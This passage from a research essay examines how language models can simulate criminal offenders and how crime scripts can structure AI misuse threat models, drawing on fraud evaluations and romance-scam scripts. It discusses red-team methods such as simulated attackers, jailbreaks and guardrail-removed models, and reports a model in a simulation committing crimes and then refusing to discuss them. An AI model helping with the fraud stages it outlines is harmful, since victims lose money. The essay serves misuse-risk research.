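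$$\tilde z=z_{\text{full}}+\alpha(z_{\text{full}}-z_{\text{clean}})$$

Each $z$ is the model's score for a possible next word, or part of a word. With $\alpha=1$, a word that scores 2 with the full profile and 1 with the clean profile gets a final score of 3. The method raised fidelity to immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4 in one model and from 15.8 to 24.4 in another. But it only makes a model follow its profile more closely, and the profile may still be wrong about criminals.

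### Refusal, caricature and excess competence

An attacker model may refuse to write an attack, and a careless experimenter could count this as a successful defence by the target system. Suppose that in 100 attempts the attacker model refuses 30 times, the target blocks 40 attacks, and 30 attacks succeed. The attack success rate is 30% if refusals are included in the total, but 43% (30 of 70) if they are excluded.

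A model may also play the role and then refuse to discuss it. In VirtualCrime, the simulated world of maps and criminal tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out crimes such as kidnapping. When Tang and colleagues later showed it the record and asked what it had done, it refused or gave no usable answer in 92% of runs, even with the mildest wording. Researchers who want to interview simulated offenders about their decisions, as criminologists interview burglars, may have the same problem.

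Models playing villains can turn them into caricatures. In one of Yi and colleagues' scenes, a scheming queen tries to charm her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. In VirtualCrime, 26 of the 133 runs with unnecessary force or destruction reached the most extreme level, such as killing someone or causing an explosion.

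Adding criminal slang to a simulated attacker may make a caricature worse, because the persona may sound less like a respected member of a crime forum. *Argot as a Trust Signal* (Hughes, Caines and Hutchings, 2023) found that people who used more slang and jargon on a large crime forum tended to have fewer reputation votes.

Models can fit in better with careful design. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes DarkBot, a system that adapts its language to each forum and draws people into revealing information about cyber threats. It held 104 live conversations on real forums, and no one explicitly accused it of being automated. Some people may still have suspected it was, and asking questions is easier than imitating someone who commits crimes.

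A model playing a beginner may be too capable for the role. It may explain its problem clearly, interpret every error message correctly and remember all the advice it receives. By contrast, one real nulled.io user had the source code for a remote-access program and wrote, "idk how to compile it". To imitate this user, the model has to act as if it lacked this skill throughout the conversation.

VirtualCrime gives only weak evidence that simulated attackers are more capable than real ones. Its most successful model did better than the five people who tried the same tasks, but two of the eight models succeeded in fewer than 17% of their runs, and the five people weren't recruited as offenders.

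Tang and colleagues' models were best at deception, while Yi and colleagues found that deceitful characters are especially hard to play. Both can be true because a model can lie effectively without convincingly imitating a particular liar. In VirtualCrime, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a driver's identity and a false booking to get a victim into a car, which counted as sophisticated because the plan was clever. Yi and colleagues asked whether a character lied in the way that particular character would.

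These failures can also offset each other. A caricatured attacker that announces its bad intentions may get more refusals than a real person would, while its excess skill may help it get past more safeguards. If the two errors cancel out, the simulation will have the right attack success rate even though the attacker behaves unrealistically. Researchers therefore need to check for each error separately, by counting how often the simulated attacker itself refuses, comparing its messages with real ones, and testing whether a supposed beginner gets stuck where real beginners do.

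### Simulating groups

Several agents can represent much of what a single persona leaves out. One agent could sell malware, another buy it, and a third launder the money, each with its own goals and reputation. Researchers have built parts of such a system, but they have done little to check whether the simulated groups behave like real ones.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a simulated social platform where agents can plan fraud in private messages and divide up the work. The experiment tests whether AI agents will collude, which is useful to know if criminals deploy groups of agents, but it doesn't show how human fraudsters organise themselves.

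VirtualCrime has teams too, and the models assigned 31% to 62% of their actions to teammates. However, one model controls the whole team, so no member can demand a larger share, lose their nerve or talk to the police. CrimeMind has residents, offenders and police, but each offender decides alone, and Zeng and colleagues compared only the locations of the simulated crimes with real data.

*Law in Silico* comes closer to real conflicts of interest. In one of its simulations, a company tries to exploit three workers, who can negotiate, sue, strike or damage its property. Over six runs, the company tried eight times to divide the workers, for example by offering bonuses to some of them. After seven of these attempts, at most one worker kept protesting. Wang and colleagues consider the contest between the company and the law realistic, but they didn't compare it with records of real disputes.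 They compared simulated crime rates with official ones in another part of the study, but there each agent made a single decision without dealing with anyone else.

Researchers could test a simulated fraud market against an event they hadn't used to build it, such as the police seizure of booter sites in December 2022. A realistic market should recover as the real one did, mainly through small new services. This would be a better test than checking whether about 9% of members end up writing half the messages, as on Dread, because researchers could adjust the settings until that happened.

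## Using crime scripts to structure misuse threat models

Criminologists use crime scripts to describe an offence step by step, including who does what, in what order and with what tools. Anyone simulating a fraud market has to specify the same details for its sellers, buyers and money launderers. A crime script can also structure a threat model, because it shows where an offender might use AI, where they could manage without it, and which parts of the crime a test of an AI model would miss.

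### Scenes, cast and tracks

Cornish (1994), in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had proposed that people remember everyday routines as scripts. The script for eating at a restaurant, for example, is to go in, wait for a table, get a menu, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish argued that offenders have routines too, and that researchers could write them down in the same form.

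*Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis, gives Cornish's joyriding script as an example. The thief gathers tools, enters a car park, loiters without attracting attention, picks a car, walks up to it, breaks in, takes it, reverses out of the bay and drives away.

Each of these steps is a scene, a part of the crime with its own smaller goal. A scene has a location, tools and a cast, which includes victims and bystanders as well as offenders. It also depends on conditions. For example, a thief may have to stop if a guard is watching the cars. Offenders also make choices during a scene, such as which car to take and whether to give up.

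A track is one particular way of committing a crime. For instance, mugging subway passengers is one track of public robbery.

Most scenes also allow more than one method. In car ringing, professional thieves steal cars, conceal them, disguise them, market them and pass them on to buyers. With two methods for each of these five scenes, there are $2^5=32$ possible combinations, though only a few will work well enough to become routine. If AI added a third method to every scene, there would be $3^5=243$ combinations, and 211 of them would use AI at least once. A simulated attacker that always follows the same combination would be a poor guide to the rest.

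Writing out every scene also exposes gaps in what researchers know. Cornish pointed out that police, who need to identify stolen cars, may focus more on how thieves disguise them than on how anyone could have prevented the theft. AI developers probably have similar gaps in their knowledge, since they mostly see the scenes in which people use their models.

### The stolen-data market

*A crime script analysis of the online stolen data market* (Hutchings and Holt, 2015) presents one of the best-known scripts of an online crime. Hutchings and Holt analysed 1,889 exchanges on 13 forums, ten in Russian and three in English, where people traded stolen card details, forged documents and related services. They sorted what people did into the nine scenes of Cornish's universal script, a general outline for any crime.

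| Scene | What buyers and sellers do |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up software and accounts, hide their identity, choose a market and learn the trade |
| Entry | Learn the market's slang and rules |
| Precondition | Obtain or make goods to sell |
| Instrumental precondition | Advertise, and let moderators test the goods |
| Instrumental initiation | Share news about the police, and negotiate |
| Instrumental actualisation | Send and receive payment |
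| Doing | Package and deliver the goods |
| Postcondition | Look after their reputations and exchange currency |
| Exit | Launder the proceeds |

Much of this script concerns trust. Buyers usually had to pay before delivery, and some sellers took the money and sent nothing. Forums therefore offered to test sellers' goods, or had a trusted member hold the payment until both sides were satisfied. Participants included moderators, administrators and teachers as well as traders, and one person could have several roles.

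A chatbot could take over some of the teaching that happens on forums. Hutchings and Holt found 33 people asking for specialist knowledge and ten advertisements for paid tuition. Some of the forums' advice was wrong. One advertiser, for example, claimed that American passports contain GPS receivers. A simulated offender that doesn't reproduce such errors may make different choices from someone who learned on a forum.

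The script also has gaps, because Hutchings and Holt couldn't read the private messages where much of the negotiation took place, and launderers seldom explained their methods in public. The posts date from 2007 to 2012. *Stolen Data Markets on Telegram* (Garkava et al., 2024) has since provided a separate script for the same kind of trade on a messaging app.

### How researchers make and check scripts

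Hutchings and Holt noted that criminologists had no established guidelines for creating or validating crime scripts. Dehghanniri reviewed the literature from 1994 to 2016 and found 100 original scripts in 61 publications. About a fifth of the publications gave no information about their data. Most of the scripts seemed to be based on intuition, and few authors had checked their quality. One team tested a script by using it to prompt ideas for prevention, but had no comparison group working without a script. Dehghanniri found no attempt to measure whether scripting techniques help. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) later extended the review to 2018.

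Different people can also write quite different scripts for the same crime. Dehghanniri gave 21 Dutch students a short training session, then showed them a 33-second video of a shop robbery on a loop for 15 minutes. Together, their scripts contained 40 distinct steps, but the number in each script varied widely. Some steps weren't in the video, such as the robber needing money and comparing several shops. The students added these from their general ideas about robbery, much as a language model might.

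In another of Dehghanniri's experiments, people who were told what a script was for tended to include details that seemed relevant to that purpose and ignore others. A developer who asks staff to script a fraud in order to find uses for AI may therefore get a script that contains too many such uses. It would be safer to ask staff to script the fraud without mentioning AI to them, and then have someone else consider where AI might help.

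Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, criticise the theory of crime scripts as well as the practice, arguing that the original idea of a script in the mind was rather unclear and is too narrow for current research. This criticism matters less for a threat model, which needs an accurate account of what offenders do, whether or not they store it in memory as a script. A developer could test that accuracy by writing a script from half of the known cases and counting the actions in the other half that it misses.

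### Kill chains and ATT&CK

Computer security has its own step-by-step models. The defence company Lockheed Martin developed the cyber kill chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives (doing what the attacker broke in to do).

A crime script usually starts earlier and ends later than a kill chain. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023) describes a ransomware script that other researchers built from Dutch court documents and interviews with experts. The script begins when people form a group, typically of about 15, and ends when they launder the ransom and divide it. A safeguard that made it harder to recruit members or launder money would not clearly fit any stage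 of the kill chain.

MITRE ATT&CK, the database of attack techniques that Anthropic's researchers used to classify banned accounts, describes technical methods in more detail than most crime scripts do. It groups techniques by what they achieve, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and attackers don't have to use them in a fixed order. But it isn't designed to describe how offenders find partners, bargain or decide to quit, and it has no category for the software that links an AI agent's steps together. A threat model can use a crime script for the whole offence and list ATT&CK techniques under the technical scenes.

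This works less well for fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) matched the stages of a fraud to a version of ATT&CK for language models. Creating a false identity and deceiving the victim both came under "LLM-supported social engineering", a label too broad to show which of the two a safeguard would affect.

### The UK fraud evaluation

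An evaluation by Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute is the closest thing so far to a test of AI models based on a crime script. They divided fraud into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, falsification, engaging with victims, evading detection and scaling up. Police and policy experts reviewed the stages, the prompts and the scoring.

The evaluation covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. For each fraud, the researchers wrote prompts for three types of actor: a person with few technical skills, a person with technical skills, and an organised group. Each actor had two prompts for every stage of the fraud, both written in an openly criminal and an innocent-sounding wording, for a total of $3\times3\times2\times12=216$ prompts. The researchers used these to run 20,088 evaluations on 14 models with various settings,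 and repeated each evaluation five times.

GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 6 for actionability, or how directly someone could use them in a fraud. It gave 88.5% of them a 1 (a refusal or no response) or a 2 (generic information), and 5.6% a 4 or more, meaning the material was at least ready to use. On a separate scale for information, 67.5% were refusals or no better than a basic web search. The comparison with web search is weak evidence about uplift, because experts judged what a search would find and nobody measured what people found without AI.

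Mai and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of the test affected actionability. The effects are in log-odds, so raising $e$ to the power of an effect gives an odds ratio. The effect of the most favourable actor type compared with the least favourable was 0.35, which means the odds of a higher score were about $e^{0.35}\approx1.4$ times as great.

| What changed | Largest difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds |
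|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.82 | 124 |
| Criminal or innocent-sounding wording | 2.86 | 17 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 6.8 |
| Actor type | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Jailbreak added to the system's instructions | 0.03 | 1.03 |

The actor type affected the results far less than the model did, so the models' responses depended more on what the prompts requested than on who seemed to be asking. This doesn't show that a novice and an organised gang would get equally far, because both had to send 12 prompts and neither could rephrase a request, ask what an answer meant or pass a task to a partner. The judge also gave an answer the same score whether or not the person asking would know how to use it.

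The prompts never adapted to the replies, so if a model refused to help with planning, the program still went on to the next prompt. In the terms used for real offenders, this simulated attacker doesn't search, makes a fixed effort and can't be displaced to another model.

A forecast of misuse would also have to account for which models offenders choose. With innocent-sounding prompts, the predicted actionability score ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a small open model altered to remove its safeguards. If blocked offenders can find and run a model like that, its score matters more than the average of all 14 models.

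The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, attributes the most useful answers almost entirely to open models with weakened or removed guardrails. But the two models altered in this way produced only about a quarter of them. These two models made up roughly 6% or 7% of the tests, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more for actionability. That is about 1.5% of all answers, while 5.6% of all answers scored that high. The rest must have come from unaltered models, perhaps including ordinary open models with weak safeguards.

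The 88.5% figure describes an earlier generation of models, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Very few answers scored 5 or 6. Those scores required tools that could carry out tasks, which Mai and colleagues considered beyond the models' abilities. By 2026, attackers were using AI agents for such tasks. The evaluation also left out images, audio and video, although many reported cases of AI fraud involve them.

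The six stages also omit elements that are common in published scripts. Leclerc and Morgenthaler reviewed 19 script studies of internet fraud and found three common elements: communicating with victims, recruiting people to help, and using money mules. The evaluation covers communication thoroughly but has no stage for recruiting helpers or moving the money. A model could therefore score badly on all six stages and still help with recruitment or moving money. A high score also doesn't mean that the offender could collect anything.

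### A script for romance fraud

In a romance scam, someone pretends to want a relationship to get money. In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) combined 50 studies into a script with nine scenes. Ten earlier models of the crime differed in length, with one listing 16 steps and others only a few. They also differed in whether they included sextortion, or threatening to release sexual images. Some more recent studies found that scammers return to earlier scenes depending on how the victim responds.

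The scenes in this table come from Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan. The other columns are suggestions for a threat model, and a developer would need to check them against real cases.

| Scene | People | What AI could add | Alternative without AI | Possible safeguards | Evidence needed to simulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup: create an identity | Scammer; sometimes a supplier of profiles | Images and life stories of invented people | Stolen photos and reused profiles | Identity checks on dating sites; refusals by AI models | **Search:** which tools scammers already know and try first |
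| Hunt: choose targets | Scammer; site users | Faster reading of many profiles | Reading them by hand, or contacting everyone | Limits on collecting profiles in bulk | **Search:** what scammers look for, and how many people they consider |
| Hook: make contact | Scammer; target; site moderators | Fluent, personal messages in many languages | Shared lists of opening lines | Limits on mass messages | **Effort:** how many messages they send before dropping someone |
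| Shift: move to a private channel | Scammer; target; messaging company | Probably little | Asking the target to move | Warnings when a new contact suggests leaving the site | **Displacement:** where scammers go when a site stops them |
| Grooming: build trust | Scammer or hired writers; victim; victim's friends | Long conversations with many people at once | Paid writers and stock messages | Detecting accounts that conduct many similar relationships | **Effort:** hours spent on each victim, and when scammers give up |
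| Sting: ask for money | Scammer; victim; sometimes an accomplice | More convincing stories, documents or voices | Familiar stories about an emergency | Refusals by AI models; scam warnings | **Search:** how the story changes after the victim says no |
| Payout: collect the money | Victim; bank staff; money mules | Probably little | Existing networks of mules | Delayed payments; questions from the bank | **Displacement:** what scammers try after a bank blocks a payment |
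| Squeeze: threaten the victim | Scammer; victim; sites that host images | Fake sexual images | Images the victim has sent | Blocks on sexual images of real people; fast removal | **Search:** which victims scammers threaten, and when |
| Aftermath: exploit the victim again | Same or another scammer; police; support services | A new false identity | Selling the victim's details | Continued support for victims | **Displacement:** how often scammers return or pass victims on |

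Estimating uplift requires comparing each use of AI with how offenders could do the same task without it. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan quote a scammers' "playbook" with ready-made greetings, so a chatbot that writes a greeting may add very little. A chatbot that can keep up hundreds of relationships for months could add a lot, since doing this by hand takes many hours.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the scenes that matter most, which it credits to Rodriguez and colleagues. They asked experts which steps of a cyberattack take at least 10% of its resources, then measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps needed. Suppose a romance scam takes 100 hours, with 2 for the setup, 80 for grooming and 18 for everything else. A model that does the whole setup saves 2 hours, while one that halves the grooming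 time saves 40. An evaluation that gives every scene the same number of prompts could easily miss this difference.

No single company could supply all the evidence in the last column. A dating site could count the messages sent before the victim moves to another app, but it wouldn't see most of the grooming. A bank would see the payment but not what the victim was told to prompt it. Victims could provide whole conversations, though they can't know how many other people the scammer had approached.

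Developers should probably write a separate script for each main type of romance scam. *A scoping review of online romance scams* (2026), which covers 62 studies, distinguishes scams that request fees in advance from those that draw the victim into an investment. Scammers may not need to invent an emergency if the victim thinks they are investing, so safeguards that look for emergency stories would miss investment scams.

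### Putting probabilities on the steps

A script becomes a quantitative risk model when researchers estimate how often people attempt the crime, how likely they are to get through each step, and how much damage a success causes. Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities to estimate the harm per year:

$$R=N\times A\times P\times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of offenders, $A$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage from a success. They estimate these first without AI and then with it to find the uplift.

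For a crime with three steps, the chance of success is

$$P=P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times P(S_3\mid S_1,S_2)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance of completing step 2 among attempts that have completed step 1. Using the chance of completing step 2 among all attempts instead can cause a large error.

Suppose scammers approach 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are trusting and 9,000 are wary. To lose money, a person has to reply, agree to pay, and ignore a warning from the bank. A trusting person has a 60% chance of taking each step they reach, and a wary person has a 10% chance.

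| Step | Trusting people | Wary people | Total | Share of those who reached this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 15% |
| Agree to pay | 360 | 90 | 450 | 30% |
| Ignore the warning | 216 | 9 | 225 | 50% |

The correct calculation is $0.15\times0.30\times0.50=0.0225$, which gives 225 victims. A survey of the whole population would find that 15% of people would reply, 15% would agree to pay if asked, and 15% would ignore a warning. Multiplying these rates as if the steps were independent gives $0.15^3=0.003375$, or about 34 victims. This prediction is too low because each step removes mostly wary people, so those who remain are more likely to complete the next one.

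Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that the average registered loss in the Netherlands in 2023 was nearly €29,000 per victim. If 50 scammers each approach 200 people a year, the correct model gives a yearly loss of about €6.5 million, and the independent model gives about €1 million.

The same mistake can exaggerate the effect of AI. Suppose better messages double the number of replies from 1,500 to 3,000, but all the extra replies come from wary people. If only 1% of them agree to pay and ignore the warning, they add 15 victims, an increase of about 7%. A model that kept the later probabilities at 30% and 50% would predict twice as many victims. We therefore can't tell how much more money scammers would make just from a test showing that AI writes more effective opening messages.

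Loops in the script cause a different problem. If the bank's warnings stop 225 payments, some scammers will ask for the money in another way. If this happens in 60% of those cases and half of the new requests succeed, there are about 68 more victims, for a total of 293. Murray and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by avoiding steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. Romance scammers often go back and try again, so a developer would need a separate calculation for each path or a simulation that allows scammers to return to earlier steps.

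Murray and colleagues have little data on real harm from AI, so they get most of their probabilities from experts. The experts give a best guess and a plausible range, discuss their answers, and then revise them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each quantity from these ranges, combines the values, and repeats this many times to show how uncertain the total is.

The experts' errors may also be linked. Suppose the true value of each of three probabilities is equally likely to be twice or half the best guess. If the errors are independent, there is a one in eight chance that all three guesses are too low, which would make the true risk eight times the estimate. If a single misjudgement about AI shifts all three guesses in the same direction, that chance is one in two. Drawing the values separately would then make a very bad outcome look less likely than it is.

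To check the method, the researchers altered three of 12 probabilities and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who disputed the three altered ones. This is encouraging, but only one expert reviewed them, and the result doesn't show that the other nine were accurate. Dividing a crime into more steps doesn't necessarily help. Murray and colleagues point out that each step can be easier to estimate and to match with a test, but that experts may imagine different versions of the crime, and their estimates may not fit together.

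Simulated attackers can help estimate some of these probabilities, such as how often a model provides a usable false identity, but not how often a bank's warning works. A script shows which probabilities came from simulations, which from records and which from experts' guesses.

### New and automated crimes

Researchers write crime scripts from past crimes, which limits their use for predicting future ones. A threat model based on the romance scams of 2015, for example, might assume that each scammer has time for only a few victims. *An introduction to crime script analysis* (2022), a methods guide, says that digital and hybrid crime requires some rethinking of the method's assumptions.

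Cornish anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that scripts change as offenders practise, find ways round obstacles and borrow from other crimes. For example, British joyriders began using a radio scanner, probably bought to avoid the police during other crimes, to find police cars and ram them. Analysts can try to anticipate such changes by combining known methods in new ways, as in the ringing example, and asking which combinations a new tool or safeguard would make attractive.

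Language models could help with this because they can propose far more combinations than a small team would think of, and experts can discard those that wouldn't work. The developer would still need other evidence to estimate how likely each remaining combination is. Cornish cautioned that studies of hypothetical crimes lack the detail, improvisation and mistakes found in real ones.

Automation can also change the script's structure. An AI agent could carry out the Hunt, Hook and Grooming scenes with hundreds of targets at once, so a scammer might no longer need to hire writers or choose between targets. The script should then show one person supervising many conversations. But the scammer still has to reach victims, win their trust and collect the money, so safeguards at those points may keep working when the methods change.

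Some crimes have no past cases to draw on. Murray and colleagues deliberately include a few scenarios that AI might make possible for the first time, and any script for these is partly guesswork. Developers can record the evidence for each scene and the date of the newest case behind it. They can then tell a scene based on this year's bank records from one that somebody imagined, and see which scenes to revise when a real case appears.
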